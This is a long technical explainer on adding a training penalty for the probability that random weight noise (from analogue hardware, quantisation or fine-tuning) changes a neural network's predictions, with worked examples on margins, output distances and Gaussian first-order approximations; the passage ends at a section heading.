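# Penalising the chance that random weight noise changes a neural network's predictions

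## Networks, weights and why weights move after training

A neural network is a mathematical function that computes an output from an input, such as a photograph, using a long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The developer then fixes the weights and puts the network to use. The weights in use often differ slightly from the trained ones, because an analogue chip stores them imprecisely or because somebody has compressed the network or trained it further. These differences can change the network's predictions. To prepare for this, a developer can add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, such as the probability that random noise in the weights shifts a prediction by more than a set amount.

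### A three-class example

A network with weights w maps an input x to an output f(x, w). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) introduces classification with the toy problem of sorting two-by-two greyscale images into cats, chickens and dogs. The smallest network for this problem has a single layer. For each class, it multiplies the four pixel values by four weights, sums the products and adds a constant, so it has twelve weights and three constants. A deep network stacks many such layers, with a simple nonlinear function between consecutive layers, and may have billions of weights, but on this problem it would still output three numbers. These numbers, called logits, are the raw scores of the classes, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

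Suppose a network gives one picture logits of 2.0 for cat, 0.5 for chicken and 1.5 for dog. It predicts cat, and the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is 0.5. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) use the difference between the logits of any two classes, and note that the difference between the top two indicates how well a prediction will hold up when the weights change. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities without changing their order. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all three, which here gives 0.55 for cat, 0.12 for chicken and 0.33 for dog.

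The training loss is a single number that measures how badly the network is doing. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and training consists of many small steps against it. For cross-entropy, the slope with respect to each logit is the softmax probability of that class, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. In the example the slopes are −0.45, 0.12 and 0.33, so a step against the gradient raises the cat score and lowers the other two.

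A penalty, or regulariser, is a term added to the loss, with a coefficient λ that sets its strength. The standard example is weight decay, which adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ pulls the weights more strongly towards zero. Developers choose λ by training with different values and comparing the results on held-out data.

### How weights come to change

Weight noise is most literal in analogue chips. On a conventional processor, moving weights between the memory and the arithmetic units takes a lot of time and energy. *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022) describes chips that avoid much of this traffic by multiplying inside the memory. Each cell in a grid stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. A voltage V on a row drives a current V × g through a cell of conductance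 g, and the currents in a column add up to the weighted sum that a layer has to compute. The weight is a linear function of the conductance, so any error in the conductance causes a proportional error in the weight.

*Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) separates these errors by when they arise. Programming error enters when the weights are written to the chip, flicker noise gives a conductance a new value at every evaluation, and drift builds up over time. The timing affects what a probability means. If programming error creates a 2% chance that the output for some photograph moves too far, about one chip in fifty will give a noticeably different, and possibly wrong, output for that photograph every time. If the 2% chance comes from flicker noise, every chip will give such an output about one time in fifty.

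A Gaussian distribution describes much of this noise well. Manufacturers can program a cell in short pulses and check it after each one. According to Yan and colleagues, this procedure, called write-and-verify, brings the programming error below 1%, and they model the remaining error as Gaussian with mean zero. Thermal noise also has a Gaussian model. Shot noise, which arises because current consists of separate electrons, strictly follows a Poisson process, but a Gaussian is the usual simplification.

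The simplest Gaussian model describes the shape of the noise better than its size. It draws the noise for each weight independently, with the same standard deviation σ. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) instead adopts a model of programming noise in which the spread depends on the weight itself and on the largest weight. Read noise also varies in size. Measurements in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) show that phase-change memory cells with a higher conductance are noisier in absolute terms, though less noisy relative to their signal. Many weights share one scale factor between conductance and weight, and *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) explains that a few large weights raise this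 factor, which increases the numerical effect of device error on all the weights that share it. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since devices on the same die have some variation in common.

Two hardware sources of weight changes are not even roughly Gaussian. Random telegraph noise makes a cell jump between two values as it traps and releases charge. A worn-out cell sticks at one value. Resistive memory cells typically wear out after about 10⁷ writes, compared with 10¹⁶ for the static memory in ordinary processors.

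Far more networks have their weights rounded than run on analogue chips. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, observes that developers typically evaluate a language model at full precision but deploy it after quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits and often reduces their storage size by a factor of 3 to 14. If the permitted values are Δ apart, rounding to the nearest one moves a weight by at most Δ/2. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classical approximation for the case of many levels, which treats the error as uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, with variance Δ²/12. When Δ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.029. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would move about one weight in twelve by more than 0.05, the maximum for rounding.

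Rounding is also deterministic, so the same weights and the same rule always give the same result. For a given photograph, the prediction either has changed or has not, with no probability involved. Gaussian noise can therefore only stand in for a rounding whose details the developer does not yet know. It is a better approximation than the shape of a single error suggests, because each logit collects the errors of many weights, and the sum of many small, roughly independent errors tends towards a Gaussian. Ferrara treats the effect on a margin as Gaussian in an appendix, but warns that a one-bit model lies well outside the small-noise regime. The noise also varies between layers. In one build labelled "2-bit", Ferrara measured 2.14 bits per weight in the perceptron layers and 4.53 in the output layer. Pandey, Chavan and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization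 Robustness in Large Language Models*, also start from a bounded error and train with Gaussian noise in its place, but they add the noise to scores inside the attention layers rather than to the weights.

Gaussian noise is a poor model of faults that flip bits. Tsai and colleagues mention random bit flips in chips that run at low voltage, and attacks that deliberately flip bits in memory. If a chip stores a weight as an 8-bit integer, flipping the lowest bit changes it by one step and flipping the highest bit changes it by 128. A single flip can therefore change one weight a lot and leave the others unchanged, whereas Gaussian noise changes all of them a little.

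Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished network on new data, is harder to classify as random noise. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) cites work by Biderman and colleagues, who compared a fully fine-tuned weight matrix with the original matrix plus Gaussian noise. They found that the two had similar spectra, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches along each of its principal directions. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) splits the change into a part that serves the new task and occupies few directions, and a remainder that behaves statistically like a random matrix. On its measure of resemblance to a random matrix, the whole update scored 93.1%, while a version cut down to thirty directions scored 1.0%. An update can therefore resemble noise overall and still contain a small part that training selected for its effect on the outputs, which zero-mean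 noise does not model.

How much a weight change raises the loss depends heavily on its direction. In *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2024) compare training on the average loss under Gaussian weight noise (random weight perturbation, or RWP) with training on the largest loss that any weight change within a given radius can cause (worst-case perturbation). On an image classifier they had already trained, the random change had to be roughly a hundred times as long as the worst-case one to raise the loss by the same amount. A low probability that random noise changes predictions is therefore weak evidence about the effect of an attacker's changes, and it is not strong evidence about fine-tuning either. In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that 100,000 random draws can miss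 the disastrous combinations even when device noise stays within the limits that write-and-verify enforces.

Weight noise also differs from input noise, which alters the photograph but not the network. Input noise enters only before the first layer, while weight noise enters at every layer. On a chip with programming error, a single draw of weight noise affects every photograph the chip ever processes.

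### The objective in its ideal form

Let ξ be the weight noise, a random vector with one entry per weight, Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The prediction change D(x, ξ) is the distance between f(x, w + ξ) and f(x, w), and the tolerance τ is the largest change the developer will accept. Other choices of distance and tolerance are possible, but this example uses the Euclidean distance between logits and τ = 0.4. Suppose one draw of the noise changes the logits from 2.0, 0.5 and 1.5 to 1.7, 0.6 and 1.8. The distance is about 0.44, which exceeds the tolerance. The change is also a label flip, because dog now outscores cat. The change probability for this picture is the probability, over all draws of ξ, that D exceeds τ.

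Training should keep the task loss low and the change probability low at the same time, on average over the n training inputs x₁ to xₙ. As a formula, the quantity to minimise is

J(w) = L(w) + λ · (1/n) · Σᵢ P[ D(xᵢ, ξ) > τ ]

where L(w) is the task loss, such as the average cross-entropy. The ingredients are all in print, but apparently no paper states this objective whole. The average probability lies between 0 and 1, which makes λ easy to interpret: at λ = 2, an average change probability of 5% adds 0.1 to the loss. The correct labels play no part in the second term, which compares the network only with a noisy copy of itself. A network that gave the same three logits for every picture, whatever the noise, would incur no penalty whatever, and only the task loss stands in the way of that solution. The contrast with RWP is that RWP averages the task loss over the noise, so that a very bad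 draw counts for more than a slightly bad one. Here a change of 0.41 and a change of 41 count the same.

Nobody can minimise J directly, because the probability has no closed form for a deep network. In a single layer, each logit is a sum of pixel values times weights, so Gaussian noise in the weights produces Gaussian noise in the logit, with a standard deviation given by a formula. A second layer multiplies noisy weights by inputs that are themselves noisy and have passed through a nonlinear function, so the result is no longer exactly Gaussian, though it may be close. Yan and colleagues drew weight noise 10,000 times for LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, and report that a Gaussian curve fitted the changes in each logit well, as it did for six other networks, the deepest with 110 layers. They acknowledge that the support for the general claim is only empirical. Even if the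 changes are Gaussian, their mean and spread must still be found for every input, and again after every training step.

Sampling avoids the formula but doesn't give a useful gradient. Suppose that D exceeds the tolerance τ for 14 of 200 sampled noise vectors, which puts the change probability at about 7%. If one weight then moves very slightly and the noise vectors stay the same, every D shifts a little, but in general none crosses τ, so the count stays at 14 and its slope is zero. At the rare points where some D does cross, the count jumps and has no slope. The underlying probability does vary smoothly with the weights in ordinary cases, but the gradient of the count doesn't reflect this, so it can't be used to choose which way to adjust the weights. Classification accuracy is also a count, and *Dive into Deep Learning* gives its lack of a derivative as a reason why it is hard to optimise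 directly. Classifiers therefore train on cross-entropy, a smooth quantity that tends to fall as accuracy rises, and the change probability needs a similar smooth replacement.

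## What counts as a changed prediction

The change probability leaves several choices open, and two developers who choose differently can rank the same two networks in opposite orders. For a trained network with weights w and a fixed input x, the definition is

p(x) = P[ d( f(x, w + ξ), f(x, w) ) > τ ], with ξ ~ N(0, σ²I)

where d is the chosen distance between outputs and N(0, σ²I) is the same independent Gaussian noise as before. Only ξ is random. The developer has to turn off any other source of randomness, such as dropout, which disables random units during training, or it will add changes that the weight noise did not cause. The definition compares each noisy copy with the trained network, so two chips that are both within τ of the original can still differ from each other by more than τ. If d is a true distance, the triangle inequality limits the difference between them to 2τ, except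 with probability at most 2p(x).

### Distances between outputs

In the three-class example, the draw that changed the logits from 2.0, 0.5 and 1.5 to 1.7, 0.6 and 1.8 gave a Euclidean distance of 0.44, while the largest change in any single logit was 0.3. The choice between these measures matters little with three classes. With 1,000 classes, a shift of 0.1 in every logit gives a Euclidean distance of 3.2, while the largest change is still 0.1. A Euclidean tolerance therefore has to grow with the number of classes.

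Both measures also count some changes that have no effect. If the noise adds 1 to all three logits, the softmax probabilities stay the same, but the largest logit change is 1. Subtracting each output's average logit from its logits before comparing the outputs fixes this. Comparing the differences between logits, as Tsai and colleagues do, also fixes it.

Measuring the change in the class probabilities avoids the problem. In the example, the probabilities go from 0.55, 0.12 and 0.33 to 0.41, 0.14 and 0.45. Half the sum of the absolute changes, known as the total variation distance, is 0.14. This is the largest change in the probability of any class or group of classes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over classes of p ln(p/q), where p is the original probability and q the noisy one, and here it equals 0.039. Swapping p and q changes the result, so it isn't a true distance.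 It also has no upper limit, and becomes very large when the noise reduces a high probability to almost zero.

A tolerance on the logits also limits these two measures. If v is the list of logit changes, the KL divergence equals ln Σ p·eᵛ − Σ p·v. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on bounded random variables, this is at most one eighth of the squared gap between the largest and smallest entries of v. If no logit moves by more than δ, that gap is at most 2δ, so the KL divergence is at most δ²/2. Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation is at most √(KL/2), which is then at most δ/2. With δ = 0.3 the two limits are 0.045 and 0.15, not far above the actual 0.039 and 0.14. However, a small KL divergence or total variation does not guarantee that the logit changes are small. If a network's logits are 20, 0 and 0 and the first falls by 5, its top probability falls by less than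 one in a million.

The coarsest criterion is the label flip, which counts a prediction as changed only if the top class changes. It suits applications that use only the label. A fall in the top class's probability from 50.1% to 49.9% counts if it puts another class ahead, even though a much larger fall from 99% to 51% does not.

### Why half the margin is enough

The label cannot flip if every logit moves by less than half the margin. Let class c have the highest logit, z_c, and let m be the margin, so that every other logit z_j is at most z_c − m. If every logit moves by less than m/2, the logit of class c stays above z_c − m/2, and each other logit stays below z_j + m/2, which is at most z_c − m/2. Class c therefore still has the highest logit.

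The limit can't be larger than m/2, because lowering the top logit by m/2 and raising the runner-up by m/2 produces a tie. In the example the margin m is 0.5, so the limit is 0.25, and the draw that moved cat down and dog up by 0.3 did flip the label. For the Euclidean distance the limit is m/√2, because the gap between two logits changes by at most √2 times that distance. In the example this is about 0.35, so the tolerance of 0.4 used earlier doesn't rule out a flip. Lowering cat by 0.26 and raising dog by 0.26 puts dog ahead, with a Euclidean distance of only 0.37.

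The probability that weight noise changes the prediction is at most the probability that it moves some logit by m/2 or more, where m is the gap between the two largest logits before the noise is added. It can be much smaller, since logits often move together. For example, if m is 0.6 or less, noise that lowers every logit by 0.3 meets the m/2 threshold but doesn't change the predicted label.

### A fixed tolerance or one tied to the margin

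A fixed tolerance suits a network whose outputs feed into a further calculation, where an error of a given size does the same harm on every input. A developer who cares about labels can instead set τ to half of each input's margin. The tolerance then depends on the weights, so training can lower the penalty by widening margins as well as by reducing the changes. Inputs near a class boundary will dominate the penalty. With a margin of 0.01, almost any noise moves some logit by more than 0.005, and about half of all draws may flip the label. With either tolerance, the penalty doesn't depend on how severe a change is, although some of the surrogates used in training also penalise severity.

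The two kinds of tolerance can respond in opposite ways to the same change in a network. Suppose a developer multiplies every weight and constant in the last layer by c. All the logits and margins grow by a factor of c, and every picture keeps the same label. Noise from the earlier layers passes through the enlarged last layer, so its effect on the logits also grows by a factor of c. Noise in the last layer's own weights has a fixed σ and multiplies the same inputs as before, so its effect doesn't grow.

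In a numerical example, the gap between cat and dog is 0.5, and each of these two sources of noise changes it by an independent Gaussian amount with standard deviation 0.2 when c is 1. For general c, the total change has standard deviation √(0.04c² + 0.04). The table gives the probability that dog overtakes cat and the probability that the gap changes by more than a fixed 0.5 in either direction.

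| Factor c | Gap before noise | Label flips | Gap changes by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 40% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.8% | 54% |

A penalty on label flips therefore favours larger logits, but as c grows, the flip probability falls only towards 0.6%, the part due to the earlier layers, which scaling cannot remove. A penalty with a fixed logit tolerance favours smaller logits, and on its own would favour the network in the first row, whose label flips in 40% of draws. The cross-entropy task loss counteracts this because it is high when the correct class barely leads, but the developer should still check flips separately after training with a fixed tolerance.

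### Noise of equal or proportional size

The definition above gives every weight the same σ. The main alternative makes the noise proportional to the weight, so a weight of 2 gets twice as much noise as a weight of 1, and a weight of zero gets none. Programming noise on analogue chips fits neither model exactly because it depends on the largest weight.

The choice matters a lot in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If we multiply the weights and constant that feed a ReLU by a positive number *a*, its output is also multiplied by *a*. If we then divide its outgoing weights by *a*, the network computes exactly the same function as before.

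Two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to the same amount of weight noise. Consider a single ReLU with an input of 1, a positive incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v, so that the output is uv. Adding independent Gaussian noise ξ₁ and ξ₂, each with standard deviation σ, to the two weights changes the output by vξ₁ + uξ₂, plus a product ξ₁ξ₂ that is negligible when σ is small. The standard deviation of this change is about σ√(u² + v²). Suppose σ is 0.01 and a prediction counts as changed when the output moves by more than 0.05. With u = v = 1, the standard deviation is 0.014 and the probability of a changed prediction is about 0.04%. With u = 10 and v = 0.1, the output is still 1, but the standard deviation is 0.10 and the probability is about 62%.

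With proportional noise, the output is uv(1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂), where ε₁ and ε₂ are the relative errors. Only the product uv matters, so the two versions have the same change probability. Both answers are valid because they describe different hardware. If every weight on the device has the same absolute error, the second version is more fragile, and a penalty with equal-sized noise will push training towards the balanced weights. If the chip scales each layer to its largest weight, the error scales with the layer's weights, and a penalty with equal-sized noise would reward a rebalancing with no practical benefit.

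Early work also used proportional changes. In *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors*, Stevenson, Winter and Widrow (1990) studied networks of Adalines, units that add up their weighted inputs and output +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. They approximated the probability that an output unit makes an error as a function of the percentage change in the weights. This probability rises with the percentage change and the number of layers, but hardly depends on the number of weights per unit or units per layer if both are around 100 or more.

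Dzwonczyk (1991), in *Quantitative Failure Models of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, a master's thesis that extends the work of Stevenson and colleagues, treats a single unit's weights as an arrow perpendicular to the plane that separates the +1 inputs from the −1 inputs. If a change in the weights turns the arrow by an angle φ, the plane tilts by the same angle. The output then changes for inputs in the two wedges between the old plane and the new one, which are a fraction φ/π of all inputs. This assumes that inputs point in all directions equally often, which is a good approximation for many inputs of ±1 but may not be for photographs.

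We can calculate this fraction for random noise. In a space of many dimensions, a random change is almost perpendicular to the weight arrow. A change a tenth as long as the arrow turns it by about 5.7 degrees, which gives a fraction of 5.7/180, or 3.2%. For a given ratio of lengths, the fraction doesn't depend on the number of weights, which agrees with the finding of Stevenson and colleagues. If the noise instead has the same σ on every weight, its length is about σ√n for n weights, so the arrow of a unit with more weights turns further unless it is also longer. More layers make errors more likely because a wrong output from one unit becomes a wrong input to the next. Dzwonczyk models such an input as a weight whose sign has flipped.

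### Changed, worse and wrong

A prediction counts as changed when it differs from what the same network would predict without noise, whether or not it is correct. Dzwonczyk defines a unit's failure in the same way, as an output that differs from what the unit would produce without the fault, so a unit without faults never fails, however badly it was trained. If a network calls a cat a dog both without noise and under every draw of the noise, the change probability for that picture is zero, although the probability of a wrong answer is one. A prediction also counts as changed when noise corrects a mistake.

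A prediction can go from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, only if the label flips, so the average error rate under noise differs from the trained network's error rate by at most the average flip probability. If the trained network is wrong on 10% of pictures and 3% of labels flip on average, the average error rate under noise is between 7% and 13%.

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) separately measure the mean squared error against the correct answers and the mean squared difference between outputs on clean and noisy inputs. For the error, they fix a probability 1 − α (0.95 in their experiments) and find the smallest θ such that the error is at most θ with at least that probability. A developer could likewise report the smallest tolerance that the change in predictions stays within on 95% of weight-noise draws.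 That figure would show how large the changes are, which a single probability at a fixed τ does not.

Levene and Harris also say that measuring robustness makes no sense for a model that fits the data badly. The extreme case is the network described earlier, which gives the same logits for every picture. Training could produce such a network by giving the last hidden layer large negative biases, so that all its ReLUs output zero. The logits then equal the output layer's biases, and the network avoids the penalty as long as those biases have no noise, or noise far smaller than τ.

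Whether a constant network has a lower total objective than a useful one depends on λ. With three equally common classes, the best constant network gives each a probability of one third, so its cross-entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10. Suppose a useful network has a cross-entropy of 0.2 and an average change probability of 5%. The constant network then has the lower total only if λ exceeds about 18. If λ is below about 0.9, the useful network has the lower total even if its predictions change in every draw, because the penalty never exceeds λ. A developer can do this calculation before training to avoid values of λ that favour the constant network.

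A change in the loss is a third quantity, different from both a changed prediction and a wrong one. Xie, He and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Neural Variability for Deep Learning*, define a stability condition with two positive numbers, b and δ. A network has (b, δ)-neural variability on a dataset S if

| E[ L(w + ξ, S) ] − L(w, S) | ≤ δ, with ξ ~ N(0, b²I)

where L(w, S) is the average loss over the dataset and E is the average over the noise. Their b is the σ used here, but δ is a limit on the change in average loss, not on the change in any one prediction. The condition contains no probability either. Xie and colleagues also call it regional flatness, and they train for it with random weight perturbation under another name.

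Neither condition implies the other. The absolute value is taken after both averages, so gains and losses can cancel. If every draw raises the loss by 0.3 on half the pictures and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, δ can be zero although every prediction has changed. Cross-entropy also depends only on the probability of the correct class, so noise that swaps the probabilities of chicken and dog doesn't change the loss on a picture of a cat. Conversely, if 1% of draws raise the loss by 50 and the rest do nothing, the change probability is at most 1%, but the average loss rises by 0.5.

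### One input, the average input and any input

So far p(x) has referred to a single input. Oh and Lee (1995) derived such a probability for networks of threshold units with one hidden layer. Their formula takes the trained weights, the input and the variance of the weight noise, and gives the chance that an output unit inverts its answer. *Computation of Adalines' sensitivity to weight perturbation*, by Zeng, Wang and Zhang, instead defines sensitivity as the probability of an erroneous output over all possible inputs, which makes it a property of the unit rather than of one input. *Computation of Madalines' Sensitivity to Input and Weight Perturbations* extends this to networks of Adalines and includes noise in the inputs.

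The objective J uses the average of p(x) over the training inputs, and the same low average can result from very different behaviour. Suppose the average is 1% over 10,000 photographs. It could be that 1% of chips change the predictions for all the photographs and the rest change none, or that every chip changes the predictions for the same 100 photographs. In the first case, the manufacturer can test the chips and discard the bad ones. In the second, discarding chips doesn't help, and the developer has to retrain the network or send those photographs to a person.

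The probability that a draw changes at least one prediction is 1% in the first case and 100% in the second. It lies between the largest p(x) and the sum of all the p(x). This is a strict standard for a large dataset, since a single photograph near a class boundary can bring the probability close to one, but PAC-Bayes theorems about test error use conditions of this kind, which must hold for all inputs under the same draw. A manufacturer may prefer an intermediate measure, such as the share of chips on which more than 5% of predictions change, which is 1% in the first case and zero in the second.

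In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) draw similar distinctions for input noise. Local robustness requires the same output for every input within a given distance of one chosen input, and global robustness requires this around every input. They object that local robustness guarantees nothing about other inputs, and that most real networks would fail the global version. Their own definition requires that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the outputs for a random pair of nearby inputs differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs. A similar rule for weight noise would allow a larger prediction change when the draw of ξ was longer. With millions of independent weights, this would make little difference because the length of ξ hardly varies between draws.

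## Computing the probability when the noise is Gaussian and small

If the weight noise is small, a network's output is approximately linear in the noise, and a linear function of Gaussian noise is itself Gaussian. The standard normal distribution then gives the probability that the noise changes the prediction. This first-order approximation needs only gradients, which training software already computes, so a developer can estimate the probability for each input without sampling noise.

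### One output

Suppose the network has a single output f, and let g be the gradient of that output (not of the loss) with respect to the weights. For a small weight change ξ,

f(x, w + ξ) ≈ f(x, w) + g·ξ

where g·ξ multiplies the noise in each weight by the slope for that weight and adds up the results. Each product gᵢξᵢ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ²gᵢ². The noise is independent across weights, so the variances add up to σ²‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The change therefore has standard deviation σ‖g‖. It exceeds the tolerance if it lands more than τ above zero or more than τ below it, so

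p(x) ≈ 2(1 − Φ( τ / (σ‖g‖) ))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t.

For the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with input (3, 4) and σ = 0.1, the slope for each weight is the input it multiplies, so g is (3, 4) whatever the trained values of w₁ and w₂. The length of g is 5, so the output has a standard deviation of 0.5. A tolerance of 1 is two standard deviations, which gives a change probability of about 0.0455. A tolerance of 2 is four standard deviations, which gives about 0.00006.

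Small probabilities are very sensitive to the formula's inputs. With τ = 2, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the probability from 0.00006 to 0.0455, a factor of about 700. A developer who has measured the device noise only roughly can therefore trust an estimate of 5% much more than an estimate of 0.006%.

The formula extends to other Gaussian noise. If the weights' errors are independent but have different standard deviations σᵢ, the variance of the output is the sum of σᵢ²gᵢ². Correlations between the errors also change the variance. If both weights in the example always have the same error, the output changes by seven times that error, so its standard deviation is 0.7 and the probability at τ = 1 rises to 15%. If the two errors are always equal and opposite, the standard deviation is only 0.1 and the probability is practically zero.

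### Several outputs and label flips

For a classifier with K logits, let J be the Jacobian, whose rows are the gradients of the logits. The logit changes are approximately Jξ, which is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance J(σ²I)Jᵀ = σ²JJᵀ. The diagonal entries of JJᵀ are the squared lengths of the gradients. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two gradients, and is large and positive when changing the same weights moves both logits in the same direction.

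In a one-layer classifier, each class has its own weights, so the logits share no noise. If the input is (3, 4), σ = 0.1 and the biases have no noise, each logit changes independently with standard deviation 0.5. The probability that the vector of logit changes has Euclidean length greater than 1 is 4.6% with one logit, 13.5% with two and 26% with three. With three logits, the probability that at least one changes by more than 1 is 13%.

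When the logits have unequal variances or are correlated, the Euclidean length no longer has such a simple distribution. A developer can still draw samples from the K-dimensional Gaussian, which takes much less computation than running the network again with new weight noise. Most of the computation goes into finding J, which normally takes one backward pass through the network for each logit. This is impractical for a language model that scores 100,000 possible next tokens.

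Label flips are simpler when there are only two classes. The gradient ∇m of the margin m is then the difference between the two rows of J. Under noise the margin is approximately Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ‖∇m‖, and the label flips if it falls below zero:

P[flip] ≈ Φ( −m / (σ‖∇m‖) )

The formula has no factor of 2 because noise that widens the margin cannot flip the prediction. With input (3, 4), σ = 0.1 and separate weights for the two classes, the margin has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71. A margin of 1 then gives a flip probability of 7.9%.

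*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) uses the special case of independent noise with equal variance on every logit as a baseline for rounding errors on graphics processors, and treats systematic departures from it as a sign of correlated noise. In a deep network, weight noise normally produces correlated noise on the logits, because they all depend on the same hidden layers. If the noise on the two logits in the example had a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the margin would be 0.32 and the flip probability would be 0.08%, about a hundredth of the probability with independent noise.

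With more than two classes, any rival can overtake the top class. The flip probability is at least the largest of the two-class probabilities and at most their sum. A cruder upper limit is the probability that the logit change has Euclidean length at least m/√2, which the earlier result showed is necessary for a flip. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also proves that result for altered images. Suppose three logits have independent noise with standard deviation 0.5 and the top one leads both rivals by 1. The two-class probabilities then give a flip probability between 7.9% and 15.7%, whereas the length-based limit is 57%.

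### When the formula is exact

The Gaussian result is exact for a linear model at any noise level. It is also exact for a deep network if the noise affects only the last layer, because the hidden layers' output h(x) is then the same in every draw. Each logit changes by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ‖h(x)‖. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) derives an exact two-class error probability of the same form for Gaussian noise in h(x) itself, where the output is also linear in the noise.

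Noise in earlier layers passes through ReLUs and can switch them on or off. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via Generalizing Noise-Resilience*, analyse an imaginary network in which every ReLU stays as it was before the noise, on or off, so each layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix once its noise is drawn. They add the noise one layer at a time. Given the noise in earlier layers, the noise in the next layer changes any later unit by a Gaussian amount. Its standard deviation is σ times the length of the noisy layer's input vector, times the length of the later unit's gradient with respect to that layer's weighted sums. The result applies to the real network in every draw of the noise that switches no ReLU.

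We can use the same quantities to split up ‖g‖². In a fully connected network without constants, it is the sum over layers of

(length of the layer's input)² × (length of the output's gradient with respect to the layer's weighted sums)²

with both lengths computed without noise. For the single ReLU with incoming weight u, outgoing weight v and an input of 1, the first layer contributes v² and the second u², which gives the standard deviation σ√(u² + v²) used earlier. A developer can read off which layer contributes most to the change probability.

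### How the approximation fails

The analysis with frozen activations fails when noise switches a ReLU on or off. Suppose the linear model with input (3, 4) feeds a single ReLU, whose output is the prediction, and the tolerance is 1. If the weighted sum without noise is 0.2, the first-order formula gives a probability of 4.6%. The true probability is 2.3%, because the output can fall by at most 0.2 and so only an increase can exceed the tolerance. If the weighted sum is −0.2, the ReLU is off and the gradient is zero, so the formula gives a probability of zero. The true probability is 0.8%, because noise above 1.2 switches the ReLU on and raises its output above 1. A penalty based on the formula would not push such a ReLU further from its threshold.

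Nagarajan and Kolter require every weighted sum to be far enough from zero to guarantee that no unit switches, but they acknowledge that real networks violate this requirement. They measured a term that grows as the weighted sums approach zero, in networks with 40 units per layer trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The term was around 10,000 when they left out the 5% of training images with the smallest sums, and around 100 when they instead left out the half of the units in each layer with the smallest sums. Where this term sets the limit, the permitted σ is inversely proportional to it, so a minority of units near their thresholds can make the permitted σ far smaller than typical units would require. The first-order formula may remain useful at larger σ, since one switch among many units need not change the output much.

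Even without switching, noise in one layer multiplies noise in the next. In a chain of 100 linear units, each with a single weight of 1, the output is the product of the weights. With σ = 0.1, the first-order estimate of the output's standard deviation is 0.1 × √100 = 1.0, but the exact value is √(1.01¹⁰⁰ − 1) ≈ 1.31. For a chain of ten units, the estimate is 0.316 and the exact value is 0.323. The true distribution is also skewed, and a Gaussian underestimates the probability of rare large increases.

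A σ that is small enough for two weights can also be too large for a wide layer. A square matrix of independent Gaussian noise with H rows has a maximum stretch, or spectral norm, of about 2σ√H. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, trained weight matrices have spectral norms of up to 2 or 3. With H = 1,000, a σ of 0.1 gives a noise matrix with a spectral norm of about 6.3, larger than that of the weights, while a σ of 0.001 gives about 0.06. "Small" noise therefore means that σ√H is small compared with the spectral norm of the weight matrix.

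Noise can also shift the average output, which the first-order formula assumes to be unchanged. The next term in the Taylor expansion is ½ξᵀHξ, where H now stands for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Independent noise has no average effect through the off-diagonal entries, so the mean shifts by

μ ≈ (σ²/2) × (sum of the diagonal entries of H)

and the change probability becomes 1 − Φ((τ − μ)/s) + Φ((−τ − μ)/s), with s = σ‖g‖. A shift of 0.25 would raise the probability in the running example from 4.6% to 7.3% at τ = 1. Halving σ halves the spread but cuts the shift to a quarter, so the shift disappears faster as the noise shrinks. In a network with millions of weights, however, many tiny shifts in the same direction can add up.

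In a ReLU network that uses no weight twice, freezing the activations makes the output linear in each weight taken alone, so the diagonal second derivatives are zero and the mean doesn't shift. The shift comes from noise switching ReLUs on or off. For example, a ReLU with a weighted sum of 0.2 and noise of standard deviation 0.5 has an average output of 0.32, because the noise can raise its output by any amount but can lower it by only 0.2. The Hessian doesn't capture this effect, because a ReLU has zero curvature on either side of its threshold.

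Yan and colleagues found that Gaussian curves fit the logit changes well. This supports the assumption here that the changes are Gaussian, but not that their mean is zero or that their standard deviation is σ‖g‖.

### Flat minimum search

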